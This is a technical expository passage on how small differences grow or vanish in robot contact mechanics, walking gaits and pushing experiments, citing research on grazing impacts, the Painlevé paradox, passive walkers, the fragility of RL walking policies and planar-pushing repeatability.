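A swinging foot whose lowest point just touches the floor makes a *grazing* contact. Near its lowest point, the foot follows a parabola with upward acceleration a. If the path would otherwise dip a distance p below the floor, the foot hits the floor at a vertical speed of √(2ap). With a = 10 m/s², a dip of one micrometre gives an impact at 4.5 mm/s. A dip a hundred times smaller reduces the speed only tenfold, to 0.45 mm/s. The impact speed per micrometre of dip therefore grows without limit as the dip approaches zero.

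*Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) credits Nordmark with deriving this square-root behaviour for a simple oscillator that can hit a wall. Differences grow in proportion when the oscillator misses the wall and follow the square root when it hits. The paper also proves that the determinant of the map's derivative stays the same across the grazing point, so the extreme stretching in one direction comes with an equally extreme squeeze in another, and the area of a small patch of states changes no more than it would without the wall.

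Grazing often leads to chaos, but not always. *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited* (Simpson and Ghosh, 2026) studies special settings in which the square-root term cancels after some number of cycles. The results explain why some physical experiments found no chaos just past the grazing point.

The outcome of a grazing contact can still vary continuously, because a lighter touch has a smaller effect. But the outcome jumps at a corner. For example, a foot that comes down at the edge of a step either lands on it or misses it, and an arbitrarily small difference in the foot's position can change which happens.

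The boundary between sticking and sliding can also produce a jump. Suppose a 1 kg block rests on a table, and friction can resist up to 4.90 N while the block is still but only 3.92 N once it slides. A steady push of 4.8999 N leaves the block in place, while a steady push of 4.9001 N accelerates it at 0.98 m/s² and moves it 49 cm in the first second.

No finite growth rate describes this jump, because 49 cm divided by the difference between the pushes grows without limit as that difference shrinks. Benettin's procedure, which estimates exponents from copies 10⁻⁴ apart, would detect the jump only if the boundary lay between the original and a copy. Even then, the measured growth would depend on that spacing.

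Greater accuracy makes such jumps rarer, whereas in chaotic motion it only delays the separation of trajectories. If a foot is equally likely to land anywhere in a 1 cm band around an edge, a 0.1 mm error turns a hit into a miss, or the reverse, in about one landing in a hundred. Halving the error makes this half as frequent, but the consequence is just as large when it happens.

Legged models have such boundaries in their normal gaits. Pace and Burden simulate a rigid-legged robot trotting, a gait in which a front leg and a rear leg land together. If the two legs land at exactly the same moment, the body stops rotating. If either leg lands first, however slightly, the body keeps a rotation that doesn't shrink to zero with the delay. An earlier analysis they cite found three separate trots close together for such a robot, and the one with simultaneous landings was unstable. *Nonsmooth optimal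 value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) plots the final body angle of a two-legged model against its initial angle. The curve has only kinks in one version of the model, but jumps in a version where the leg forces change abruptly with the contact mode.

Pace and Burden also prove that the jumps and kinks disappear under certain conditions. Each leg must be able to hit the ground without instantly changing the velocity of the body or the other legs, so the legs affect one another only through forces that act over time. A springy, damped connection between leg and body can achieve this. The conditions are demanding because the legs must be inertially separate from the body in every direction of motion. The theorem also does not cover grazing contacts.

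### When rigid-body mechanics leaves the outcome open

In all these cases, the exact state still determines what happens. It does not always do so if the bodies are perfectly rigid and friction follows Coulomb's law, under which the friction on a sliding contact is μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. Paul Painlevé drew attention to this problem in 1895.

Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, explain it with a falling rod whose lower end slides along a rough floor. The floor can push the tip up with a force N but can't pull it down. The tip's vertical acceleration is

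b + p·N,

where b is the acceleration it would have without the floor's force, and p is the effect of each unit of that force. Normally p is positive, because pushing up on the tip makes it go up. But a larger N also brings more friction, which turns the rod. If μ is large enough, this turning drives the tip down faster than N can push it up, and p is negative. There are then four cases:

| b | p | Possible motions |
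| --- | --- | --- |
| negative | positive | The tip keeps sliding, with N = −b/p |
| positive | positive | The tip lifts off |
| positive | negative | The tip lifts off, or keeps sliding with N = −b/p |
| negative | negative | None |

In the last case, the tip can't stay on the floor because any upward force would drive it further down, and it can't leave because without that force it would fall back.

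For a uniform rod, p can become negative only if μ is above 4/3, and a sliding rod can reach the paradox only if μ is above about 1.54. Most pairs of materials have a μ well below 1, but the threshold falls toward zero as more of the rod's mass sits near its centre. Champneys and Várkonyi connect the paradox to the judder of chalk pushed across a blackboard and to similar judder in robot arms. *The Geometry of the Painlevé Paradox* (2021) also cites experimental evidence of the paradox in a robotic system.

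Real chalk always does something, and Champneys and Várkonyi regard the paradox as a failure of the theory. Predicting what happens next requires adding something the rigid model omits, such as slight deformation of the surfaces. They expect real objects to be extremely sensitive at these points. The positions and velocities of the rigid parts then don't fully describe the state, because tiny deformations also affect the motion.

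Simultaneous impacts cause the same trouble with ordinary amounts of friction. In *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, Halm and Posa (2021) describe a phone that falls flat and lands on two corners, A and B. If both corners hit at exactly the same time, the phone may come to rest. If A hits first and sticks, the phone rotates until B hits, then pivots about B while A lifts off. If B hits first, the result is the mirror image. When a 15 cm phone is tilted by a hundredth of a degree, one corner is 26 micrometres higher than the other, so at 2 m/s it lands 13 microseconds later. Halm and Posa note that collisions often happen on scales far too small for a robot's sensors to resolve.

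Two landings almost never happen at exactly the same time, but if a body is already touching one surface, a single new impact is enough to create the problem. In one of Halm and Posa's examples, a model of two rods joined at the hip takes a very wide step, with 156 degrees between its legs. When the front foot lands, a standard impact model allows three results for the back foot: it lifts off, slides or stays put. In another example, a box slides along the floor into a wall. It comes to rest if the wall and floor impacts are simultaneous in the equations, and it tips away from the wall if the wall impact comes first.

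Many simulators pick one of these outcomes by a fixed rule, so a policy can learn to rely on a result that the real robot may not reproduce. Halm and Posa instead compute a set of physically reasonable outcomes. Some of them may never occur, but a controller that works for the whole set doesn't depend on the simulator picking the right one.

### Contact that removes differences

Contact can also remove differences. Kong and colleagues drop balls from slightly different places onto a frictionless slope, where they slide instead of bouncing. After landing, all the balls are on the surface and moving along it, so they no longer differ perpendicular to the slope. The saltation matrix therefore multiplies differences in position and velocity by zero perpendicular to the slope and by one along it.

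If friction stops the balls where they land, all velocity differences vanish too. Position differences along the line of flight also vanish, because a ball slightly behind another on the same path hits the same spot and sticks there. A single landing without a bounce can therefore remove a difference completely, whereas smooth motion with a negative exponent shrinks it steadily but never to zero.

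Objects that lose energy don't always end up in the same place. If two blocks start sliding at 1.00 and 1.01 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.4, friction stops both, but the difference in their initial speeds leaves them permanently 2.6 mm apart.

Soft surfaces also have mixed effects. *iLQR for Piecewise-Smooth Hybrid Dynamical Systems* includes a ball landing on ground that acts like a spring and damper. The velocity no longer jumps, and as the ball sinks in, the damper removes energy that a spring alone would return. But the ground's force still starts abruptly, so the timing term remains.

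Robots can deliberately use contact to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a robot pushes a rectangular part toward a wall, and the part is tilted by 2 to 5 degrees. One corner touches first, and the push turns the part about that corner until its side is flat against the wall. This removes the differences in tilt and in distance from the wall without the robot having to measure the tilt, though the part may still be anywhere along the wall. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) credits Mason with the idea of pushing as a mechanical funnel that reduces uncertainty without sensors. It also simulates a gripper closing on an object from different starting positions, where the first finger to touch the object pushes it toward the other. *Robust Pushing* (2024) searches for pushes that bring an object from many possible positions to a single one. It traces this approach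 to Lynch and Mason, who in 1995 planned pushes that keep a flat pusher against a flat side of the object.

Contact can bring different starting positions to the same final position, but only if they start within the same range. If a robot pushes a square part against a wall, a starting tilt of 44 degrees may bring one side flat against the wall, and a tilt of 46 degrees the next side. Contact removes the differences between tilts on the same side of this boundary, but it turns a two-degree difference across the boundary into a quarter turn.

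Feeling for contact can help when the uncertainty is too large for a fixed sequence of movements. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) compares six planners for a robot arm with seven joints. Some produce one fixed sequence, while others produce plans with different continuations for different contacts. At the highest level of motion uncertainty, only planners that could react to contacts found even a partial solution within 50 minutes.

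In a repeating gait, differences between runs grow between landings and may shrink at each landing. Kong and colleagues find the net effect by multiplying the matrices for all the smooth phases and switches in one cycle. The gait is stable against small disturbances if every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below one, except for an eigenvalue of exactly one that arises because a run that is only ahead or behind in the cycle stays that way. As a simplified example, suppose a difference in tilt triples while the walker stands on one leg. If the next landing keeps a fifth of it, the difference shrinks to 60% of its previous size with every step. If the foot lands differently and keeps half, the difference grows by 50% per step, even though the landing still reduces it.

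## When does a small difference make a walking robot fall?

A walker can fall even when its gait shrinks small differences from one step to the next, because a larger difference can take it outside the range where the shrinking works. In other gaits, small differences keep growing but the walker never falls. Passive walkers, which have no motors or sensors and walk down a gentle slope under gravity alone, provide simple examples of both. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a two-legged passive walker that topples from every standing position but walks stably downhill.

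### The stride map of a passive walker

Much of the theory uses a model that Garcia and colleagues introduced in 1998. The model has two rigid legs hinged at the hip, a heavy point mass at the hip, and almost weightless feet. During a step, the stance leg tips over its foot like an upside-down pendulum while the other leg swings forward. When the swinging foot lands, it sticks to the ground and the legs swap roles.

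Because the feet weigh almost nothing, two numbers determine the state just after a landing: the angle θ of the new stance leg and its rate of rotation ω. The *stride map* S turns these numbers into their values just after the next landing:

(θ, ω) after landing n + 1 = S( (θ, ω) after landing n ).

A steady gait is a fixed point of S, a pair of values that S leaves unchanged. Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, studied a slope of 0.004 radians (about a quarter of a degree). The fixed point for that slope is θ = 0.1534 and ω = −0.1561, in units that set leg length and gravity to one. If the legs are a metre long, the hip moves at about 0.49 m/s just after each landing. Landing multiplies the hip's speed by cos 2θ, which is 0.953 here, so it removes about 9% of the kinetic energy. The walker regains the same amount on its way down to the next landing.

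Near this fixed point, small errors shrink from step to step because the eigenvalues of S's derivative are all smaller than one in magnitude. By the measures used for trained policies, the gait is stable and has a negative Lyapunov exponent.

### Steeper slopes and chaotic walking

On steeper slopes, the walker stops repeating a single step. In *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2016) computed the gaits at slopes between 0.015 and 0.019 radians. They credit Garcia and colleagues with these two limits, which appear in the table below.

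| Slope (radians) | Slope (degrees) | Lasting gait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.015 | Below 0.86 | The same step every time |
| 0.016 | 0.92 | Two different steps in alternation |
| 0.0178 | 1.02 | A cycle of four different steps |
| 0.019 | 1.09 | Chaotic, with no repeating cycle |
| Slightly above 0.019 | Slightly above 1.09 | None |

Repeated doubling of the cycle's length is a common route to chaos. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (Kutz, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) explains it for systems in which an energy supply balances losses that rise steeply with energy. It relates such systems to x → rx(1−x), the map used with r = 3.9 in the earlier one-line example of chaos. The map settles on one value when r is between 1 and 3, and alternates between two values when r is between 3 and about 3.45. Above about 3.57, it is chaotic for most values of r.

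A passive walker similarly gains energy from the slope, and it loses a larger share of its speed on landing when it takes a longer step. A long step can therefore leave the walker slower than usual, which changes the next step. On a steep enough slope, this correction may overshoot every time.

In *Compass-Like Biped Robot Part I*, Goswami, Thuilot and Espiau (1996) also found period doubling and then chaos on steeper slopes in a model with heavier legs. *A study of the passive gait of a compass-like biped robot* reports that changing the robot's mass or length ratio also takes the gait through increasingly complicated patterns.

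On a slope of 0.019 radians, the simplest walker keeps walking, though its steps keep varying slightly. Two copies that start almost identically soon take different steps, but neither falls, so a chaotic gait does not imply a fall. Whether the walker falls depends on whether its state stays inside the gait's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the motion settles into that gait.

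The last row of the table shows what happens when they don't. As the slope increases, the chaotic gait visits a wider range of states. At about 0.0190 radians, this range touches the edge of the basin, and the lasting gait disappears. Obayashi and colleagues found that the basin itself changed only slightly between 0.016 and 0.019 radians, while the gait went from two alternating steps to chaos.

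### Why the basin is thin

The regular gait at 0.004 radians has very little room for error. Wisse and colleagues found that the passive walker's basin covered only 0.3% of the area of the largest basin that any control of the swinging leg could achieve.

The walker can fall backward or forward. If it is too slow after a landing, the stance leg doesn't make it past vertical and the walker falls backward. For the gait at 0.004 radians, the hip of a walker with one-metre legs needs about 0.47 m/s to get over the top and has 0.49 m/s, so losing 2 cm/s would stop it. Some starts slightly above this limit also end in a backward fall, but only after a few successful steps. If the walker is too fast, it falls forward because the stance leg tips over before the other leg has swung far enough forward to catch it.

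Obayashi and colleagues explain the thin shape by tracing successful steps backward in time. A tipping leg moves away from the states in which it would just reach vertical and stop. Backward in time, it moves toward those states, so the starting states that lead to a successful landing all lie in a narrow strip beside them. In a linear approximation, the growing part of the leg's motion increases nearly fiftyfold during one step of the gait at 0.004 radians. Small errors still shrink from one landing to the next, so the timing and mechanics of the foot strike must undo almost all of this growth, which they can do only within the narrow strip.

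The basin also has an intricate shape. If the stance leg barely gets over the top, it lingers there and the step takes much longer. The other leg keeps swinging at its own rate, so it may already be swinging back when it lands. Starts near one end of the strip therefore lead to quite different landings from starts near the middle. When Obayashi and colleagues required one more successful step, the strip of good starts became a thinner V. Requiring another step cut a slit into the V, and requiring several more produced a pattern of stripes. Starts that lead to lasting walking then lie next to starts that lead to a fall, at finer and finer scales.

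A fractal boundary reduces the benefit of accurate measurement. If the starting state is known to within ε, the share of starting states whose outcome is uncertain is proportional to ε for a smooth boundary and to ε^α for a fractal one, where α is less than one. If α were 0.5, measuring the starting state 100 times more accurately would reduce that share by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for a smooth boundary.

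Wisse and colleagues enlarged the basin by adding a damped spring at the hip that quickly moves the swinging leg to a fixed angle in front of the stance leg and keeps it there. The controller only has to switch the spring's target at each landing. Stiffer springs gave much larger basins, while the fixed point stayed in approximately the same place. A walker can therefore have almost the same steady gait on even ground whether it tolerates large disturbances or hardly any. The spring can't prevent backward falls, because the swinging leg in this model is too light to affect the current step.

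### Walking for a long time before falling

A basin has a sharp edge only if nothing disturbs the walker after the start. Real ground is uneven at every step. Byl and Tedrake (2009) argue in *Metastable Walking Machines* that walking robots are best described as *metastable*, meaning that they can walk for a very long time but, under many kinds of random disturbance, are certain to fall eventually. The useful measure is then the expected number of steps before a fall.

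To calculate it, Byl and Tedrake divide the possible states after each step into small cells and add one more state for a fallen walker. They then find the probability T_ij that a walker in cell i will be in cell j after the next step. If m_i is the expected number of steps from cell i to a fall, then

m_i = 1 + Σ T_ij · m_j,

where the sum runs over all the cells in which the walker is still upright.

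As an invented example, suppose a walker is either steady or wobbling. At each step, a steady walker has a 2% chance of starting to wobble. A wobbling walker has a 70% chance of recovering, a 20% chance of continuing to wobble and a 10% chance of falling. On average, the walker falls after 410 steps if it starts steady and after 360 if it starts wobbling. The difference is only 50 steps because a wobbling walker usually recovers and then has the same prospects as any other steady walker.

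Byl and Tedrake applied this method to a *rimless wheel*, which has spokes but no rim, so each spoke in turn acts as a stance leg. McGeer had shown that such a wheel slows down exponentially on level ground but can roll steadily down a slope, where it regains the speed it loses. Byl and Tedrake's wheel had eight spokes and rolled down a slope that averaged 8 degrees and varied randomly at each landing, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. It was expected to take about 643,600 steps before stopping, so its chance of failing within 1,000 steps was 0.16%.

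The influence of the wheel's starting speed roughly halved with every step, which would leave about a thousandth after ten steps. The wheel usually went from an ordinary speed to failure in a single step, after an unlucky combination of slopes, rather than slowing down gradually.

Two passive walkers with heavier legs were compared on ground whose slope averaged 4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. One took an expected 180,000 steps before falling and the other about 20. On a constant 4-degree slope, both have a stable gait and would walk forever if started inside that gait's basin. The main visible difference is that the second walker's basin is narrower. A negative exponent would indicate that both gaits are stable against tiny disturbances, but not that one walker lasts 9,000 times as long on the varying slope.

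If a walker earns one point for each step it completes and the episode ends when it falls, its expected total reward is the expected number of steps before it falls. Byl and Tedrake point out that standard methods for estimating future reward could therefore measure this number on robots with too many moving parts to analyze with a grid of cells.

### Pushing two learned walkers

In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) applied a related method to neural-network policies. Their simulated walker is 1.6 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms, and has a torso and two legs with knees and pointed feet. They trained several policies with PPO, rewarding forward speed and slightly penalizing large torques, and kept the one with the highest reward.

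Talele and Byl first tested the walker on flat ground without disturbances and recorded its state at 250 successive landings of the left foot. The states stayed within a limited region but showed no repeating cycle. They describe the gait as "stable (never-falling) – and chaotic". They inferred this from the pattern of states and did not calculate an exponent, so a very long cycle remains possible.

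To study falls, researchers simulated a walking robot one gait cycle at a time (one step with each leg), with and without a push to the torso. If the cycle ended in a state unlike any they had stored, they stored it and simulated the same pushes from there. If the state was close to a stored one, they treated the two as the same. Once no new states appeared, they could calculate the expected time to a fall for any mixture of these pushes.

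Each push in the first test was 1,000 newtons forward or backward for 8 milliseconds, which changes the average speed of a 70-kilogram body by about 11 cm/s. The expected time to a fall was 32 gait cycles, or about 16 seconds, with a push in 60% of cycles, and about 117 cycles with a push in 20%. Talele and Byl call these cycles "steps", but each is a full gait cycle. At both rates, the walker fell about once every 20 pushes.

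A second policy, trained with random pushes, lasted an expected 10,467 cycles in the heavier test, more than 300 times as long as the first. Its undisturbed gait was also chaotic, so chaos in the undisturbed gait didn't distinguish the policy that fell within seconds from the one that lasted more than an hour. The comparison involves only one selected policy of each kind, so the ratio could be quite different for another pair.

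The timing of a push also mattered. In a test with 20 kinds of push and a 2% chance of a push in each cycle, the second policy lasted an expected 4,900 cycles. When Talele and Byl removed pushes in the first tenth of a second after the left foot landed, the expected number of cycles rose to about 958,000. In the full test, the walker received an average of about 20 of these early pushes before it fell.

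Pushes that were harmless on their own could also cause falls in combination. With 600-newton forward pushes alone in 40% of cycles, the calculation gave no falls, and the same was true for backward pushes of that size. When forward and backward pushes were mixed at the same overall rate, the walker fell after an expected 32,260 cycles. One push can move the walker to a state it would recover from unless the next push came from the opposite direction, so testing each disturbance separately would miss such sequences.

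The method behind these figures groups nearby states into cells and treats all the states in a cell as identical, so it can miss a fall that occurs only in a small part of a cell. An infinite expected time to fall means only that no path between the stored states ends in a fall. This matters less for comparing policies, because the differences in expected time were very large.

### A slightly changed network and a sudden misstep

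The pushes in these tests were brief but strong. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied a much subtler disturbance, a single training update to a finished policy. The update changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions. The starting state and the physics stay the same, so the update can affect the body only by changing the actions.

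Researchers tested 600 policies, 200 each from TD3, SAC and PPO. For each method, they trained with 20 random seeds and saved ten policies from each run. They copied each policy 1,000 times and gave each copy one update, using a different random batch of data. They then ran each updated policy for up to 1,000 steps from the same starting state in Brax, a simulator that can run many episodes in parallel. The bodies included a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and HalfCheetah. Neither the policies nor the physics had any randomness during these runs, so all the variation in total reward came from the updates.

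TD3 and SAC used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0003. At that rate, one Adam update typically changes a parameter by no more than about 0.0003.

To count the failures, Rahn and colleagues defined the *left-tail probability*. If Y is the total reward after a random update, then

LTP = P( 0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y) ),

where mode(Y) is the most common reward. They estimated it by sorting the 1,000 rewards into 100 bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. If the most common reward is 4,000 and 50 of the 1,000 updated policies earn less than 2,000, the left-tail probability is 5%. Comparing with the mode instead of the mean keeps the failures themselves from lowering the standard.

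For many policies, some tiny updates cut the reward by more than half. The probability of such a drop, called the left-tail probability, was as high as roughly 10%. It could differ greatly between policies with similar average rewards, so the average wasn't enough to identify the fragile ones. Other policies had no such drops in 1,000 sampled updates, though their true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

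Rahn and colleagues then looked at how the failures happened. For each body, they picked ten TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they compared a successful run, with a reward within 10% of the average, and a failing run, with less than half of the most common reward. In nearly all the pairs, both runs earned reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing run suddenly stopped earning much. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes returned to its earlier rate.

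When a changed network failed, it had usually walked as well as the others until one misstep. In an example with the two-legged walker, the gaits looked alike until right before the fall. Bodies can move differently and still earn equal rewards, so the runs may have diverged well before the misstep, and the difference may have mattered only when one of them reached a state from which it couldn't recover.

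Some gaits seem to come closer to such states than others. In one comparison, two SAC policies for the hopper earned similar rewards, but the fragile one had a curved posture and was sometimes faster than the steadier one, which stayed upright. The failures remained when Rahn and colleagues started the ant and the walker from states collected during training, so fragility also didn't depend on the particular starting state.

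They also trained new networks to imitate the actions of the TD3 policies. On the two-legged walker, the imitators' average reward had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the originals, but the correlation for the left-tail probability was only 0.22. For HalfCheetah, both correlations were about 0.98 or higher. So a network can reproduce a walker's average performance without reproducing its tendency to fall after a small change.

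These experiments are closely related to per-step certificates because a parameter update, like a sensor error, shifts the action a little at each step. But we can't use the results to calculate a failure rate for a particular bound η on that shift, because Rahn and colleagues measured changes in reward, not the size of the changes in action. A parameter update also shifts the action the same way every time the walker returns to a given state, whereas a sensor error may differ each time.

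### When separation changes the outcome

A rough calculation connects chaotic separation with the risk of falling. Suppose a policy falls in a fraction q of its episodes, and a tiny difference grows so quickly that two runs are effectively unrelated for most of an episode. The chance that exactly one of them falls is then

2q(1 − q).

This is 18% when q = 10% and about 0.2% when q = 0.1%. The undisturbed walker that Talele and Byl observed never fell in 250 cycles. If q is zero for that gait, separation changes where each foot lands but does not make the walker fall.

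A small difference therefore has a high chance of changing the outcome only if it grows and the gait comes close to the edge of its basin often enough. Fast growth with a wide margin produces different walks that all succeed. When the margin is narrow, even slow growth can be dangerous, and a single disturbance can cause a fall without any growth beforehand. The formula doesn't apply when the difference between two runs stays small, because they then meet the same dangerous moments in nearly the same state and usually have the same outcome, even if q is high.

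### Human walking

Byl and Tedrake (2008), in *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain*, note that neither real robots nor humans repeat exactly the same stride, because even carefully prepared ground is never completely flat.

Some of this variation may be a sign of health. In healthy young adults, stride durations have long-range correlations, so the duration of one stride is statistically related to those of strides much later in the walk. According to *Phase resetting and intermittent control at critical edge of stability* (2018), this pattern tends to disappear in elderly people and neurological patients. The paper describes it as a possible marker of fall risk but notes that few studies have examined what produces it.

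Researchers also calculate divergence exponents from recordings of human walking. They find two moments in different strides when the body was moving in nearly the same way, then measure how quickly the two motions diverge over the next step or stride. This short-term exponent is positive for normal walking, even though healthy people rarely fall.

A positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the gait itself is chaotic. Suppose a quantity halves at every step and then receives a random disturbance with a standard deviation of one. If its values at two moments in a recording differ by 0.01, the values one step later will typically differ by about 1.1, because each received its own disturbance. The difference has grown about a hundredfold, even though the system is stable and would halve any difference without the disturbances. Simulations avoid this problem by giving both copies of the system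 the same disturbances, which is impossible with a person walking.

Even an exact exponent for steady walking would describe only how small differences develop. Recovering from a trip may require a quick, long step that never occurs in the recording. Two people with the same exponent can therefore differ greatly in how large a stumble they can recover from, much like the two passive walkers that lasted 20 and 180,000 steps on equally rough ground.

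## How repeatable are real pushes, grasps and insertions?

Most of the growth rates and fall counts so far come from equations or simulators, which could exaggerate the effect of small differences. Experiments on real objects avoid this problem, because if a robot repeats the same movement many times and the results differ, the cause is physical. Pushing a block across a table is a simple case, with one object, one point of contact, and speeds low enough that the block stops almost as soon as the robot does.

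In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) automated pushing experiments at MIT. An industrial robot arm used a vertical steel rod about a centimetre thick to push flat steel shapes, each weighing about a kilogram, in straight lines over plywood, polyurethane and two hard plastics, ABS and Delrin. The arm positioned the rod to within 0.1 mm, and cameras tracked the object to within 0.5 mm and half a degree. After a 5 cm push, the arm dragged the object back toward the middle of the surface if necessary and pushed again. The experiments covered eleven shapes, with about 6,000 pushes for each combination of shape and surface.

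Simple models of pushing use a single friction coefficient for each surface. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption by sliding a steel square over four surfaces. The coefficient varied from place to place, with a standard deviation of 0.016 on Delrin and 0.064 on polyurethane. Sliding also polished the surfaces, and after 100 passes the coefficient on Delrin had dropped from 0.16 to 0.12. On polyurethane, friction was about one and a half times as strong in some directions as in others.

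### One push, repeated a hundred times

Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, used the same equipment to repeat each push 100 times. Every push was 1 cm long and moved at 20 mm/s, so it lasted half a second. The rod started at one of 11 points along the side of a square block. The push angle ranged from −1.5 to +1.5 radians in steps of 0.1, where zero is straight at the side and 1.5 is almost parallel to it. In total, there were 341 different pushes and about 34,000 repetitions.

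The repetitions were identical to within the precision of the robot's motors and sensors, but their results followed three patterns. Some pushes were convergent, with the block ending in nearly the same place every time. Others were divergent, with the block's paths spreading apart. A few were multimodal, with the final positions forming separate clusters.

The standard deviation of the block's movement was between 10% and 40% of the average movement, or 0.5 to 2 mm for a push that moves the block 5 mm on average. The cameras' error is close to 0.5 mm, so measurement noise could account for some of the spread in the steadiest pushes. Bauza and Rodriguez attribute most of the spread to the pushing itself. The spread differed by up to a factor of ten between pushes, and the same contact points and angles gave noisy results on different surfaces. Camera noise alone would be unlikely to vary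 with the angle of the rod in this way.

### Friction that depends on direction

The clusters could reflect branching between contact modes, with the rod sticking to the block in some repetitions and sliding along it in others. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, found a less dramatic explanation for a related set of experiments, in which the MIT robot made 2,000 identical 15 cm pushes in a row on each of the four surfaces. Each push began at right angles to the block's side.

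The pushes were identical only relative to the block. Dragging the block back to the middle left it facing a slightly different way each time, and the robot aimed its next push to match. On plywood, one push might therefore run along the grain and another across it. When Ma and Rodriguez plotted the paths relative to the table instead of the block, paths with different starting directions seldom crossed. The block's final rotation followed a clear curve when they plotted it against the starting direction.

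They then fitted a curve for each surface and measured how much variation remained around it. The table gives standard deviations for all 2,000 pushes and the typical error left after the fit. The position columns refer to the direction in which the block moved furthest.

| Surface | Rotation, all pushes | Rotation, after fit | Position, all pushes | Position, after fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
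| Plywood | 4.74° | 2.07° | 8.57 mm | 3.39 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.53° | 1.14° | 11.39 mm | 1.56 mm |
| ABS | 3.21° | 2.99° | 5.31 mm | 3.21 mm |
| Delrin | 1.28° | 1.28° | 3.21 mm | 1.61 mm |

The starting direction accounts for about 94% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in rotation on polyurethane and about 81% on plywood. It accounts for only 13% on ABS, and the explanation fails on Delrin. Ma and Rodriguez think wear caused much of the remaining spread on ABS and Delrin, because the block kept sliding over the same tracks and polishing them.

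The block followed the same tracks because of how the robot collected the data. Each cycle of pushing and dragging turned the block by an amount that depended on the direction it was facing, so its direction in one cycle affected its direction in the next. On ABS, the block kept to one direction for about 150 pushes, then settled into another. It had one favoured direction on plywood and none on polyurethane. Because the starting directions formed clusters, the final positions did too. Ma and Rodriguez also simulated the cycle on plywood with direction-dependent friction. From six starting directions, the block always turned to a stable direction in fewer than 50 cycles.

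*A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* had offered a different explanation a year earlier, suggesting that gradual wear had produced the clusters in the real data. Its simulation drew the friction at random for each push, and the final positions formed a single peak instead of clusters. Wear and direction may both have contributed, but only the direction-based explanation is supported by a fitted curve.

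This analysis covers one kind of push, so we can't tell from it how much of the spread in the 1 cm pushes has the same cause. The long pushes were also more repeatable relative to the average movement, with standard deviations of about 2% to 13%.

### Hidden state is different from chaos

The grain of the plywood and the wear on the Delrin are examples of *hidden state*, which affects how things move but is missing from what the robot measures. If h stands for everything hidden, a step of the physics is

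s(t+1) = f( s(t), h, a(t) ),

where s is the measured state and a is the action. Two pushes with the same s and a can then end differently because h is different.

Unseen weight inside an object is another common source of apparent randomness. *Omnipush* (Bauza, Alet and colleagues, 2019) recorded 250 pushes of each of 250 objects built from interchangeable aluminium sides. Some objects had the same outline but carried an extra 60 or 150 grams on one side, which changed how they turned under the same push. The standard deviation of the objects' movement was 21.9 mm. A network trained on all the objects together, without information about which one was being pushed, had a typical error of 7.2 mm. A method that was first given 50 pushes of the new object reduced this to 4.9 mm. Bauza and colleagues estimate that with thousands of pushes of a single object, the error would be at most 3.6 mm.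 Much of the first network's error therefore came from missing information about the object's shape and weight.

In chaotic motion, the robot may be measuring everything that matters, but never precisely enough, because greater accuracy only delays the separation of two runs. Hidden state often has a much milder effect. If the final rotation changes smoothly with the direction of the grain, a robot that measures this direction ten times more accurately can predict the rotation about ten times better. Researchers can tell the two apart by holding the suspected hidden quantity fixed and repeating the movement. If hidden state caused the spread, most of it should disappear. If the cause was chaos, the spread will remain, because some tiny difference in s always survives. (Both can also act together, when a hidden difference in friction provides the small initial error that chaotic motion then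 enlarges.)

A certificate that limits only the robot's actions does not account for hidden state or chaos. In the polyurethane experiment, the rod followed the same path relative to the block to within a fraction of a millimetre in all 2,000 pushes, so the best possible per-step certificate, with η = 0, would describe the robot's behaviour almost perfectly. The block's final position still had a standard deviation of 11 mm. The certificate limits differences in a, whereas hidden state enters through h, and chaos enlarges existing differences in s.

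### A peg that misses its hole

An 11 mm spread may not matter if the block only has to end up somewhere on the left half of the table. In other tasks, a much smaller error decides between success and failure. Suppose a robot lowers a round peg straight into a hole, and the peg can be off-centre by up to c before it hits the rim. If the robot's estimate of the hole's position has an error with standard deviation σ in each horizontal direction, the peg goes in with probability

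P = 1 − exp( −c² / 2σ² ).

The peg enters 86% of the time when σ is half of c, 39% when σ equals c, and 12% when σ is twice c. A fourfold increase in error therefore turns a fairly reliable task into one that usually fails, even without chaos.

Small differences in the commands can also add up until the peg misses the hole. If the robot controls the peg's velocity, a steady error of 0.1 mm/s moves the tip 1 mm off course in ten seconds. A certificate might guarantee that each command is accurate to 0.1 mm/s, but the peg could still hit the rim if the clearance is less than a millimetre.

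The formula assumes that the robot doesn't react when the peg touches the rim. *ContactKernels* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reacting helps. Its controller simulates 16 candidate movements 20 times a second, favours those that bring the peg closest to its goal, and starts to carry out the resulting movement. In the ordinary version, the candidates vary equally in all directions, so the robot may keep trying to push through the rim after hitting it.

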